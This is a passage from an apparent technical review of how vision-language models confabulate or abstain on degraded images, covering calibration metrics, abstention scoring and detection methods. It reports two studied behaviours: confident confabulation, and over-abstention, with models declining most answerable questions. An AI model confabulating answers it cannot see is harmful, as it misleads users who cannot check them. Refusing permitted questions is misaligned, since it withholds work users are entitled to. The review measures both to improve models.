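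Ferdous's companion study contains a real case very close to this example. Qwen2-VL-2B's verbalized confidence was about 90% nearly every time, and the model's accuracy averaged 90.4% across all conditions. Its verbalized confidence had an ECE of 0.011 but an AUROC of only 0.56. Its internal confidence had a worse ECE, 0.053, but a better AUROC, 0.95.

Rescaling doesn't fix a nearly constant confidence signal. In the earlier study, Ferdous tried temperature scaling, which adjusts all confidences with a single number fitted on clear images. It cut the ECE on clear photos from 0.090 to 0.002 but raised it from 0.650 to 0.756 in the darkest condition. The scaling raised confidence overall, which brought it closer to the model's accuracy on clear photos but further from its accuracy on dark ones.

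AUROC considers only the order of the confidences, so a model that states 99% for right answers and 98% for wrong ones gets a perfect score. It is also unreliable when there are few errors. Accuracy on Ferdous's roughly 100 clear photos was 99%, so the AUROC for them compares a single wrong answer with all the right ones. One error is too few to support his description of the gap between internal and verbalized confidence on these photos as statistically robust.

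At the other extreme, AUROC has to approach 0.5 once the image contains nothing useful, because no signal can separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones. In fog, the AUROC of Qwen3-VL-2B's internal confidence fell from 0.98 at 62.5 metres to 0.89 at 15.6 metres and 0.53 at 1.95 metres. The model's fault was that its confidence stayed high when every answer was a guess, since an AUROC near 0.5 is expected at that point. A tester can see this fault only by comparing or combining steps. When Fauzan and Surya combined the fog and water results at visibilities of 15.6 metres or less, Qwen3-VL-2B's answers with at least 90% internal confidence were right only 45% of the time.

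It is best to report average confidence and accuracy at each step, and one AUROC for all steps together. Adding ECE allows comparison with older work.

### Size and compression

The companion study also compares three versions of Qwen2-VL that fit on the same 16 GB graphics card. Two are quantized, storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16 to save memory. The figures are averages over clear photos and 18 degraded conditions.

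| Measure | 2 billion parameters, 16-bit | 2 billion parameters, 4-bit | 7 billion parameters, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.4% | 88.8% | 93.5% |
| AUROC of internal confidence | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| AUROC of verbalized confidence | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Replies with a usable confidence number | 99% | 64% | 100% |

Quantizing the small model barely changed its accuracy but made its internal confidence much less informative. A developer who checked only accuracy after compressing a model would miss this. The larger model had the most informative internal confidence even though it was compressed, but its verbalized confidence remained a weak signal.

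Ferdous then set a confidence threshold at which each 4-bit model would answer 90% of clear photos, and applied the same threshold to degraded ones. In the darkest condition, the larger model answered only 39%, and all of those answers were correct. Under severe glare, the smaller model answered 65%, and 18% of those answers were wrong.

This is more encouraging than the fog study, where internal confidence stayed high even with blank images. But the larger Qwen2-VL still got 80% of the darkest photos right, so Ferdous never tested the threshold on images with no recognizable content. Anyone who uses such a threshold should also test it on blank images.

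### What is known about larger models

The fog study and both of Ferdous's studies cover only open models with at most 7 billion parameters, so their figures should not be applied to the much larger models behind commercial services. Existing tests of those larger models either are old or leave out some of the four measurements.

Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025), in *Know What You do Not Know*, tested GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, leading models in 2023 and 2024. They added noise, blur or JPEG compression to images at five levels and checked more than 3,700 answers by hand. As the images got worse, accuracy fell faster than verbalized confidence, which mostly stayed between 80% and 100%. In one example, GPT-4V reported 95% confidence that a sheep had a tag on its ear, then 95% confidence that there was nothing unusual after some noise was added.

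These models were free to decline, and GPT-4V did so most often on blurred images. The models recognized blur as a problem more readily than noise, and sometimes mistook a noisy photo for a pointillist painting. They did much worse at counting, where the ranges they gave as 95% likely to contain the true number usually contained it less than 25% of the time. GPT-4V declined 9 of 208 counting requests, Gemini declined 2, and Claude declined none.

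GPT-4V also had the lowest calibration error, but this partly reflects the scoring, since the researchers left refusals out of both accuracy and calibration. The test sets were small, with 36 easy questions, 29 hard ones and 13 counting tasks. The proprietary services didn't supply token probabilities, so there are no figures for internal confidence.

The 2026 tests of larger models mostly concern text. On the clean digital text in *Hawkeye*, GPT-5 needed 6.3 pixels to get 90% of the characters right and the older GPT-4o needed 7.2, compared with a usual limit of about 5. At 4 pixels, GPT-6 Astra read 27% of the characters. Tang and Shin scored only the transcripts, so these results don't show whether the models detected the failures.

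Vohra and Xu come closer to measuring confident confabulation because, in their test with random codes, they also recorded whether a model claimed to have read each code and how confident it said it was. The letters were 4 to 128 pixels tall, and the table gives the letter height at which a model read half the codes on the smallest and largest images.

| Model and setting | Image 1,024 pixels wide | Image 8,000 pixels wide |
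|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, default | 4.2 pixels | 12.0 pixels |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, "high" | 4.2 pixels | 13.2 pixels |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, default | 4.7 pixels | 14.4 pixels |
| Qwen3.8-27B, default | 5.4 pixels | 15.1 pixels |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, "high" | 4.2 pixels | 15.7 pixels |

Their results also show that verbalized confidence can be mistaken for overconfidence. On codes far too small to read, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol counted as highly confident 98% of the time, but in every one of those replies, the model had said that the code was unreadable and was confident about that. A prompt should therefore ask how likely the transcription is to be correct, and a tester should record refusals separately.

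### Finding where people stop reading

A model's threshold is hard to interpret without a human threshold to compare it to. Fauzan and Surya did not test human readers, so they can't tell whether a wrong answer in moderate fog was a confabulation or a failure to recognize something a person could still see.

*Reading the Unreadable* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives a good procedure for finding the limit of what people can read. For the ReasonText benchmark, the researchers used photos taken at both high and low resolution, so they knew the true text. Five people drawn from a group of ten tried to read each word in the low-resolution version and skipped it if they couldn't. They first saw the word alone and, if nobody got it right, saw it again with its surroundings.

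At least one person could read 1,754 of the 3,985 words in isolation, and 709 more with their surroundings visible. Nobody could read the remaining 1,522. The benchmark excludes those from scoring because a correct answer could be a lucky guess, but a test for confabulation requires such words. Counting a word as readable if even one person can read it also makes sense for such a test, because it avoids penalizing a model for reading a word that is hard but possible to read.

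The surroundings of a word made a large difference to models too. Gemma 4 31B, prompted to use context, read 70% of the words that people could read only when the surroundings were visible. When the researchers masked everything except the text, it read 30%. People and models therefore need to see the same image, or the comparison will confuse differences in eyesight with differences in available context.

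Whether people can read text in an image depends on how the text is drawn as well as its size. In *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026), ten people read images that contained one text drawn in contours and another formed by shading. At 512 by 512 pixels, they read 99.7% of the contour text and 96.3% of the shaded text. At 64 by 64 pixels, they read none of the contour text but 98.7% of the shaded text. Having people check every degradation step is therefore safer than calculating a human limit from letter height.

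### A test with shrinking text

For receipts, the whole procedure might look like this:

1. Collect at least 100 clear receipts whose totals the model reads correctly. Include some on which the item prices are missing or don't add up to the total, so that the model can't work it out from them.
2. Shrink each original so that the digits are 24, 17, 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 and 3 pixels high. Make every copy directly from the original, and keep it within the service's size limits so that the service doesn't shrink it again.
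3. Show the same copies to at least five people, who type the total or skip it. Let them enlarge the image on their screens, and start with the smallest copies so that nobody remembers a total from a clearer one.
4. Give each copy to the model in a new conversation. Record the answer, whether it declines, its stated confidence in the transcription and, if the service supplies them, the token probabilities. Ask once as a user would and once with an option saying that the text is too unclear to read.
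5. Add receipts with a blank space where the total should be. Also compare the model's answers with the totals of other receipts to see how often a guess would match by luck.
6. Continue to smaller sizes until accuracy is no better than that rate of lucky matches.

Enlarging the shrunken copies back to full size is a different test, because it changes the number of visual tokens and can affect accuracy by itself. *Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on questions about fonts, sizes and colours, and the model's accuracy fell by 4.4 percentage points when the images were enlarged to twice their original size. Accuracy fell by more than 12 points when they were reduced to a quarter, although models could still identify colours more than 97% of the time. Tests should therefore use the image sizes that the real system will send and measure each kind of detail separately.

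Shrinking an image file is also an easier test for the model than using real camera footage. Tang and Shin had people film text while walking backwards, which reduced the median letter height from 28 to 10.9 pixels and added real blur and video compression. They took the true text from the first, clear frame. This method is easy to repeat with a phone, but later frames may no longer show all of the text, so people need to check those too.

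Suppose the results show that people can read half the totals when the digits are 4 pixels high and the model can read half at 6 pixels, but the model doesn't decline half until 3 pixels. The blind-spot width is then log₁₀(6 / 3) = 0.30. Most of the wrong totals between 6 and 4 pixels are misreadings, which a model that could resolve finer detail could avoid. Below 4 pixels, most totals are illegible to people too, and a model that still gives specific amounts is mostly confabulating.

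## Scoring answers and refusals together

Each test described so far produces right answers, wrong answers and refusals. Accuracy, the share of all questions a model answers correctly, treats wrong answers and refusals the same, so a tester can't tell from accuracy alone whether a model has stopped confabulating.

Suppose two models receive the same 100 questions about images of receipts, and only 60 can be answered from the images. Model A answers all 100. It gets 54 of the answerable questions right and 6 wrong, and confabulates on the 40 unanswerable ones. Model B gets 46 of the answerable questions right and 2 wrong, and declines the other 12. It declines 30 of the unanswerable questions and confabulates on the other 10.

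Model A is more accurate than Model B, 54% to 46%, but it also gives 46 wrong answers, including confabulations, while B gives 12. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and declining earns 0, A scores 54 − 46 = 8 and B scores 46 − 12 = 34.

### What each measure counts

The table also includes a model that declines every question, because such a model appears excellent on some measures. Wrong answers again include confabulations, and *c* is the penalty for each wrong answer.

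| Measure | Calculation | Model A | Model B | Declines everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right answers / all questions | 54% | 46% | 0% |
| Coverage | questions answered / all questions | 100% | 58% | 0% |
| Risk | wrong answers / questions answered | 46% | 21% | undefined |
| Abstention recall | unanswerable questions declined / all unanswerable questions | 0% | 75% | 100% |
| Abstention precision | unanswerable questions declined / all questions declined | undefined | 71% | 40% |
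| Over-abstention rate | answerable questions declined / all answerable questions | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| Effective reliability, *c* = 1 | (right answers − *c* × wrong answers) / all questions | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0 |

Risk, the error rate among the answers given, does not show how many answers were withheld. Yao and colleagues tested several ways of withholding doubtful answers from Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions about charts, maps and web pages. When they used the model's verbalized confidence, 78% of the remaining answers were right, compared with 65% when they used its internal confidence. But verbalized confidence had lower effective reliability (0.156 against 0.169). The published scores imply that verbalized confidence let through only about 27% of the answers, while internal confidence let through 56%.

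Risk estimates are also unreliable when a model has answered few questions. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) advises against interpreting risk measured on fewer than 50 answers. Even Model B's 12 errors in 58 answers are consistent with a true risk from about 12% to 33%. To show with 95% confidence that risk is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 answers with no errors.

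### Where this scoring came from

Selective prediction means letting a model withhold an answer when its confidence is too low. C. K. Chow published a paper on it for character recognition in 1957, and *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) credits his 1970 paper with the optimal rule for balancing errors against the penalty for declining.

*Reliable Visual Question Answering* (Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to questions about images and introduced a score called effective reliability. The models of the time had no way to decline, so the researchers added a rule that withheld any answer if the model's confidence fell below a threshold. They tested four models on about 106,000 questions from VQA v2, a benchmark of everyday photos. The table gives the results for CLIP-ViL, the most accurate of the four, with effective reliability in points per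 100 questions.

| When CLIP-ViL declines | Coverage at 1% risk | Effective reliability, *c* = 1 | *c* = 10 | *c* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | not possible | 47.7 | −153.3 | −2,162.8 |
| When its top answer has a low probability | 6.8% | 54.8 | 21.9 | 2.8 |
| When a trained selector expects an error | 15.7% | 55.5 | 25.9 | 8.0 |
| Exactly when it would be wrong | 65.7% | 70.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 |

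CLIP-ViL was 70% accurate, but when its own probabilities determined which questions it answered, it could answer only about one in 15 at 1% risk. The selector, a small network that took the model's internal representations of the image, question and answer as input, more than doubled that share. Higher accuracy didn't guarantee better decisions about when to decline. CLIP-ViL was 2.5 points more accurate than ViLBERT, but ViLBERT answered slightly more questions at 1% risk when both relied on their own probabilities.

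The original scoring by Whitehead and colleagues is too lenient for unreadable text because it penalised an answer only if it matched none of the ten human answers that VQA v2 has for each question. A confabulated date that one annotator had also guessed would therefore earn partial credit. For receipts, a tester should accept only the exact total and mark any specific answer to an unanswerable question as wrong.

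These measures are still used, for example on the newer models Idefics3 and Qwen2-VL in *Evaluating the Impact of Post-Training Quantization on Reliable VQA with Multimodal LLMs* (2026). *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction* (2025) notes that models with human-level accuracy on VQA v2 still did poorly at selective prediction on it. The selector in *SIEVES* (2026) also judges the image crops that a model relied on, which raised coverage at set levels of risk by up to six times over selectors that ignored them.

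Current models can decline in their own words, which is the biggest change for testers. A threshold clearly determines whether a model answers or declines each question, but a written reply may be neither a clear answer nor a clear refusal.

### When a guess is worth the risk

Let *p* be the probability that an answer is right, and let a wrong answer cost *c* points. The expected score for answering is:

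*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × *c*

Declining earns zero, so answering pays only if *p* − *c* + *pc* > 0, which rearranges to:

*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

The break-even probability is 0.5 for *c* = 1, 0.75 for *c* = 3 and 0.9 for *c* = 9. Accuracy-only grading corresponds to *c* = 0. A model that is 83% sure that a blurred digit is a 3, as in the earlier example, should give that answer if the penalty for an error is 3 points and decline if it is 9.

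The same threshold applies to a model's overall results. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a rescaled version of this score and shows that it is positive only if the model's accuracy on the questions it answers exceeds the threshold. Model B is right in 46 of its 58 answers, or 79%, so its score stays above zero until *c* reaches about 3.8. At *c* = 9, B scores −62 and A scores −360, both lower than the 0 a model would score by declining every question.

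When Kalai and colleagues put the scoring rule in the prompts for their SimpleQA experiment, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by declining every question. Stating the rule did help at a penalty of 1, where GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. The questions were about facts, so the experiment doesn't show how well models adjust to a stated penalty when they are unsure what an image shows.

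### Who sets the penalty

Whitehead and colleagues leave *c* to whoever deploys the model, because it depends on how much harm an error does there. An accounts office, for example, can estimate it from staff time. If a clerk spends one minute on each receipt the model refuses, a right answer saves that minute. A wrong total that takes ten minutes to find and correct wastes nine minutes more than a refusal. That makes *c* = 9, so the model should give a total only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. The penalty should probably be much higher when a blind person, who may have no way to check the answer, asks about the expiry date on a medicine.

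The developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know which of these users the model is serving. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to match the penalty to real harm in every case, and propose including a confidence threshold, even an arbitrary one, in each test question. That makes the grading fair, since the rule is in the prompt. They concede that people rarely state a threshold in ordinary prompts, so a test that leaves it out is closer to normal use. A tester preparing a model for one job should run the test both with and without the threshold.

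Whatever penalty testers choose, they should publish the underlying counts. Readers can then work out that Model B scores higher than Model A once the penalty for an error exceeds about a quarter of the credit for a right answer.

The counts also let readers adjust for how often unanswerable questions occur in practice. They make up 40% of the test in the example, but might make up only 5% in an office with decent scanners. If both models kept the same rates of error and refusal, A would then score 71 at *c* = 1 and B would score 68, because B's unnecessary refusals would outweigh the confabulations it avoided. At *c* = 3, B would be ahead again, by 60 to 42. Abstention precision would also fall from 71% to about 16%, although the model hadn't changed. Abstention recall and the over-abstention rate don't depend on the share of unanswerable questions, so they are better for comparing results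 from different test sets.

### A model that declines nearly everything

*VisionTrap* (Saadat, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,500 questions with no right answer about 300 pictures of impossible or fictional things, such as what a mechanical horse consumes to keep its machinery running. LLaVA 7B, an older open model, declined 96.7% of them, the highest rate of the four models tested. But it also declined 97.2% of 1,000 answerable questions about ordinary photos. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 60% of the unanswerable questions, the lowest rate, but only 15% of the answerable ones, so it could often tell the two apart.

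The prompt may explain LLaVA's result. It told models to write only an option number, or 5 if the answer was uncertain. This version of the test listed no options, so 5 was the only number in the prompt. When the researchers added four options, LLaVA hardly ever declined and mostly picked option one. LLaVA therefore looked like the most cautious or the most reckless of the four models, depending on the format. Neither result is good evidence of whether it recognised an unanswerable question.

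Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*, designed a score that gives no credit to either extreme:

PECS = accuracy on answerable questions × max(0, abstention recall − over-abstention rate)

Under the Penalized Epistemic Calibration Score (PECS), Model A and the model that declines everything both score 0, while Model B scores 0.77 × (0.75 − 0.20) = 0.42. The researchers used PECS on 1,404 pairs of simulated physics videos. In each pair, one video or the question about it made the outcome impossible to determine. When the prompt didn't mention declining, GPT-5 Pro was 72% accurate but had an abstention recall of 18%, for a PECS of 0.126. Gemini 2.5 Flash was 63% accurate with a recall of 49%, for a PECS of 0.292, the highest of the 16 models. PECS is useful for ranking models because nobody has to choose a penalty, but for the same reason a buyer can't use it to judge whether a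 model makes too many errors for a particular job.

*Lost in Contrast* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler score, decision utility, which gives one point for a right answer and one for declining an unanswerable question. Model B would get 76 points and Model A 54, but a model that declined everything would still get 40. Decision utility also scores a wrong answer the same as an unnecessary refusal. The paper also reports effective reliability at penalties of 1, 10 and 100, which shows whether a gain in decision utility depends on the points for declining.

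A test can miss over-abstention if its answerable questions are too easy. Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, checked for it by asking models to explain what was in each of 176 images, and no model declined. But a model that refused every question about small print could still pass, because it can describe a scene without reading the print. The answerable questions should require the same kind of detail as the unanswerable ones.

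### Deciding whether a reply is a refusal

Searching replies for phrases such as "I can't" or "I don't know" is easy but unreliable. "The last two digits are lost in the smudge" is a refusal without any of these phrases, while "The total is 47.80, though I can't be certain" contains one but still gives an amount. Mixed replies like the second can mislead more careful methods too. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, used AI-assisted labelling under a written rubric to sort text-only models' replies to maths and coding questions. In one set, a second pass found that the first had given too much credit to 10 of 37 replies, nine of them mainly because of how it handled mixed content.

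A sensible rule is to count any reply that gives a specific answer as an answer, however much it hedges, because a hurried reader or a program will use the answer anyway. Suresh and colleagues count hedged answers this way and separately flag replies that mix refusal with an attempt to answer. The flag matters because one retrained version of InternVL3-2B refused 84% to 99% of unanswerable questions, depending on the prompt, but up to 33% of its replies were mixed.

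Partly legible totals need finer scoring than "answer" or "refusal". A model that reads the 47 on a receipt and says it can't make out the cents has given a useful reply that fits neither label. *Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026) calculates coverage and risk for each claim in a reply. The 47 and the cents could then be two claims, one answered and one declined. Character error rate is less suitable because, as described earlier, it can reward inventing the cents.

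Large tests usually rely on another AI model to sort the replies, and its mistakes can distort the comparison. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), the judge, Llama 3.3 70B, agreed with human labels 88% of the time. It was right about 94% of the replies it labelled refusals, but it found only 75% of all refusals. Such a judge would miss 10 or 11 of Model B's 42 refusals. If the scoring software counted those as wrong answers, B's score at *c* = 1 would fall from 34 to about 24. Model A never declines, so it would lose almost nothing. These mistakes therefore penalise the more cautious model, and the penalty grows with *c*.

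Asking a judge which of two replies is better introduces a different bias, against replies that express doubt. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) used an older Llama model to judge replies from GPT-4o against those from the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo. The judge preferred GPT-4o's replies 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time after the researchers added words of doubt to them without changing the content. Judges should instead answer narrow questions, such as whether the reply gives a specific amount and whether that amount matches the true one.

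Pramono and colleagues used a majority vote of three judges. All three agreed on at least 88% of replies in every task and dataset, but this doesn't prove that they were right, since judges may make the same mistakes. A tester should hand-label a sample with plenty of refusals and hedged answers, and report the judge's errors on each.

Requiring a fixed format, with one field for the answer and another for the reason, makes replies easier to sort but can change whether the model abstains. When Pramono and colleagues asked for this kind of structured output, abstention recall rose from 49% to 54% for Gemini 2.5 Flash but fell from 35% to 15% for LLaVA-Video-7B.

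### Refusals that give the wrong reason

A model may decline a question about a smudged total on a receipt on privacy grounds. The refusal counts towards abstention recall, although the model may not have detected the smudge. Suresh and colleagues therefore sort refusals by whether the model cites insufficient visual evidence, cites safety or gives no clear reason. Without special instructions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 312 of 900 unanswerable questions, and 92 of those refusals gave no clear reason.

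Many individual replies can also change while the overall refusal rate stays steady. Adding an instruction to refuse only unsafe requests lowered Qwen's overall refusal rate by just 1.6 points, but 21.8% of its replies moved to a different category. Moving an instruction from before the question to after it changed the category of 21% to 32% of replies across the three models. A tester comparing two prompts should therefore compare the replies question by question as well as in total.

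In MoHoBench, Zhu and colleagues also have GPT-4o compare each reason a model gives for declining with a reference reason written for that question. A test of unreadable images can do the same if its builders recorded why each detail was missing. A model is right to decline when a thumb covers the total, but if it gives blur as the reason, the user will probably hold the phone steadier and not move the thumb.

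## Detecting doubt without retraining the model

A developer can use a score that counts both errors and needless refusals to compare ways of getting a model to decline when it should. Several of these methods leave the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, unchanged. Some involve only rewording the prompt or asking the question several times, which anyone can do. Others use the model's probabilities for each token of the reply. The most demanding methods read or alter the model's activations, which only someone who runs the model can do.

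| Method | Access it needs | Labelled examples it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to decline | Any chat window or API | A few, to choose the wording |
| Second call that checks the answer | Any chat window or API | A few, to choose the wording |
| Agreement between several answers | An API that allows random sampling | Some, to set a threshold |
| Repeat runs with altered images | Token probabilities | Right and wrong answers, to train a classifier |
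| Contrastive decoding | Probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every step, and control over the next token | A few hundred, to choose the wording |
| First-token probe | Scores for the whole vocabulary at the first step | Answerable and unanswerable questions |
| Activation probe | The weights | Answers marked right or wrong |
| Feature steering | The weights, plus a second network that breaks activations into parts | Answerable and unanswerable questions |

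### Telling the model that it may decline

In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) measured how much a prompt can achieve. Their benchmark, MM-AQA, has 2,079 questions. Of these, 553 come from MMMU, a set of university-level questions with images, and 1,526 are about long documents. The researchers made 942 of the questions unanswerable, for example by covering at least 70% of a picture with black rectangles, dividing its brightness by 15, hiding pages of a document, or rewriting a question to ask about something the image doesn't show. Two models checked every altered question, and human annotators confirmed 98% of a sample.

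The researchers compared three set-ups. In the first, their prompt didn't mention declining to answer. In the second, they told the model to say "I Don't Know" if it was unsure, and added that wrong answers could do extreme harm and that the user would go to prison for them. The third added a verifier, a second call to the same model that could replace the first answer with "I Don't Know".

| Model and set-up | MMMU: answerable questions right | MMMU: unanswerable questions declined | Documents: answerable questions right | Documents: unanswerable questions declined |
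|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no mention of declining | 60.7% | 1.2% | 67.3% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, high-stakes instruction | 59.7% | 41.7% | 64.6% | 71.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, instruction and verifier | 36.3% | 90.1% | 45.4% | 94.3% |
| GPT-5, no mention of declining | 68.3% | 4.9% | 62.9% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5, high-stakes instruction | 61.8% | 37.2% | 61.2% | 53.5% |
| GPT-5, instruction and verifier | 57.1% | 64.0% | 57.3% | 74.5% |
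| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, no mention of declining | 50.0% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 3.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, high-stakes instruction | 47.3% | 18.2% | 59.8% | 37.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, instruction and verifier | 35.7% | 59.3% | 42.7% | 74.6% |

With the instruction, Claude declined 40 percentage points more of the unanswerable MMMU questions, and the published totals imply that it declined only about 5% of the answerable ones. The models could apparently already recognise many of these questions as unanswerable. Both checking models came from the same families as the tested ones, and they had usually judged the questions unanswerable when asked directly. *From Knowing to Abstaining* found a similar gap between judging a question unanswerable and declining to answer it.

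The high-stakes instruction both permits declining and threatens consequences, so the comparison can't show whether the threat helped. Results from another prompt suggest that the threat isn't needed. Madhusudhan and colleagues asked Claude to work out what evidence was present and what was missing before deciding whether to answer. On MMMU, it then declined 62.8% of the unanswerable questions and got 64.3% of the answerable ones right, both higher than with the high-stakes instruction. On documents, it declined 82.8% of the unanswerable questions, but its accuracy on answerable ones fell to 46.4%. With a prompt for step-by-step reasoning that didn't mention declining, it declined only 1.6% of the unanswerable MMMU questions.

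The verifier raised abstention much further. With it, Claude declined about half of the answerable MMMU questions, and roughly half of those extra refusals replaced answers that would have been right. Across the 553 MMMU questions, the verifier removed about 70 right answers and about 190 wrong ones. That is a net benefit if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good. But 46% of these questions were unanswerable. If only 5% were, the same rates would make the verifier's benefits and harms roughly equal. The verifier may have been too strict because its prompt described approving a wrong answer as worse than abstaining. Having the two calls exchange arguments for up to three rounds didn't improve the balance overall.

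How often Claude declined to answer also depended on what the researchers had changed. With the high-stakes instruction and step-by-step reasoning, it declined 78.5% of the MMMU questions with broken wording, but only 43.3% of those whose image was dark, blurred or had bars across it, and 26.2% of those with most of the image masked or cropped away. Each of these groups has only 60 to 80 questions. Madhusudhan and colleagues suggest that broken wording is easy to notice, while a model is more likely to guess when the question makes sense and part of the image is visible. Claude declined 86.4% of the document questions after the researchers hid pages or obscured figures, perhaps because a missing page or a fully blurred chart is more obvious than a diagram with pieces left. The MMMU questions also came with answer options, which make guessing easier.

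Newer models have replaced all three, so the percentages do not show how current products perform. The scoring was also crude, because the researchers counted refusals by searching replies for set phrases.

A milder instruction can be enough for everyday photos. In *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?*, Wang and Nalisnick (2026) added noise, blur or pixelation to 1,000 photos and asked GPT-4o-mini and several open models to sort them into ten categories. Accuracy fell as the damage increased. When the prompt also told the models to return "unknown" for ambiguous images, they rejected more of the badly damaged photos and were much more accurate on the photos they did classify.

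To measure needless rejections, the researchers ran a separate test that mixed 1,000 real heart traces with 500 images of random lines, and told the models to reject anything that wasn't a trace. GPT-4o-mini rejected all the random lines, but only 36% of its rejections were correct, so it must also have rejected nearly 900 real traces. Qwen2 7B rejected almost no real traces and accepted almost no random lines, while the much larger Qwen2.5 72B wrongly rejected about three quarters of the real traces.

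Rejection prompts hardly helped with photos of galaxies. Accuracy fell as human annotators disagreed more about a galaxy's shape, but the models didn't reject the doubtful images often enough to offset the drop. Wang and Nalisnick suspect that the models lack the knowledge of galaxies needed to detect ambiguity. The same could happen with an unfamiliar script or a specialist form.

Instructions to admit uncertainty have almost no effect on some models and make others decline too many questions. Yao and colleagues told Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer "I don't know" if it was uncertain, and it almost never did, even on sets of text questions where it got more than half wrong. In *Dr. No*, an instruction to abstain raised the share of unanswerable UNK-VQA questions that LLaVA-1.6, an older open model, declined from 33.2% to 93.8%, but its accuracy on the answerable ones dropped from 37.5% to 6.1%. Developers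 should therefore test an instruction on the model they will use it with, on both answerable and unanswerable questions.

### Comparing several answers

A model that is uncertain about what an image shows may give different answers to the same question when its tokens are chosen with some randomness. A developer can collect five or ten answers and have the system abstain unless most agree. This works with any API that allows random sampling, but each extra answer adds to the cost.

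Agreement between answers is a reasonable signal for detecting misread text. In text-reading tests by Yao and colleagues, it worked best on average among the methods that needed no training. They measured agreement by how closely the characters matched. That is too lenient for amounts, so a system that reads receipts should require identical answers.

The method fails when every answer comes from the same prior. In the earlier example of a blurred digit, the context favours a 3 over an 8 by 10 to 1, and the pixels reduce the odds to 5 to 1. A model that samples according to those odds writes 3 in 83% of its answers. If the blur destroys the digit completely, only the context is left, and the model writes 3 in 91% of its answers, so they agree more even though the image contains less information.

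The usual sampling settings make this worse. Temperature controls how random the choice of tokens is, and values below 1 favour likely tokens. At a temperature of 0.6, odds of 10 to 1 become about 46 to 1, so the model would write 3 in 98% of its answers. Agreement is more useful for an invoice number than for a date or total, because the rest of the receipt suggests a date or total, but nothing on the page makes one guess at the invoice number likelier than another.

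Results on unanswerable questions have been poor. Madhusudhan and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and abstained if no answer had a majority. The method declined only 17.3% of the unanswerable MMMU questions, and accuracy on the answerable ones fell from 60.6% to 49.0%. It declined 69.2% of the unanswerable document questions, but accuracy on the answerable ones fell from 66.7% to 41.4%.

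A refinement called semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning, so that "car" and "automobile" count as the same answer, then measures how widely the answers spread across the groups. In *Dr. No*, semantic entropy did no better on UNK-VQA than the token probabilities of a single answer, which require much less computation.

Asking Claude to rate its own answer worked better on documents. When Madhusudhan and colleagues treated any rating below 5 out of 5 as a refusal, Claude declined 76.6% of the unanswerable document questions and still got 60.1% of the answerable ones right. With the same rule on MMMU, Claude declined 58.9% of the unanswerable questions and got 47.7% of the answerable ones right. The researchers used the test questions to choose the best cut-off for each part of the benchmark, so results on new questions would probably be somewhat worse.

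Wang and Nalisnick used variation differently: they asked for 20 descriptions of each image and measured how much they differed. For everyday photos, the descriptions varied more as damage increased, and more for the photos that the models rejected. This method needs no labels and can show in advance whether a rejection prompt is likely to work on a new type of image. For the galaxies, variation stayed flat however much the annotators disagreed, which was a correct sign that the prompt would fail.

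### Asking again with a worse image

Changing the image between runs tests more directly whether an answer depends on it. In *HalluPrism*, Prakash, Dasgupta and Chakraborty (2026) ran each question seven or eight times. They used the original image first, then blurred, cropped, darkened and noisy versions in separate runs, then a blank image. In one or two further runs, they told the model to recheck the image or reversed a relation in the prompt, such as left and right. They used changes in the answer and in internal confidence to calculate separate scores for damaging the image, removing it and changing the prompt.

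Replacing the image with a blank one had little effect on the models' confidence. The removal score is the confidence with the blank image divided by the confidence with the real one, capped at 1. The average score ranged from 0.91 to 1 across four open models and four benchmarks. The models also gave the same answer to both images in 37.6% to 96.5% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. Chance explains some of these matches, because many of the questions had only two possible answers. Still, agreement among repeated answers is weak evidence if the model would have given the same answer to a blank image.

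Prakash and colleagues trained a classifier on the three scores to identify failures. On VizWiz, which contains questions from blind photographers, the AUROC rose from 0.707 with internal confidence alone to 0.817 with the three scores. On a benchmark about spatial relations, the gain was only 0.002. Because *HalluPrism* treats errors on VizWiz as answerability failures, the classifier was mostly separating wrong answers from right ones, although the paper presents this as diagnosing the type of failure.

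Combining the scores with simple formulas made the decision to abstain worse. The researchers tried three formulas, including one that multiplies internal confidence by 1 minus the largest of the three scores. For Qwen3-VL, internal confidence alone separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.81, while the best formula reached 0.73. The removal score is probably part of the reason, because it was nearly always close to 1. With the multiplication formula, even an answer with 95% confidence gets a combined score below 0.01 if its removal score is 0.99, and almost every other answer also scores below 0.01.

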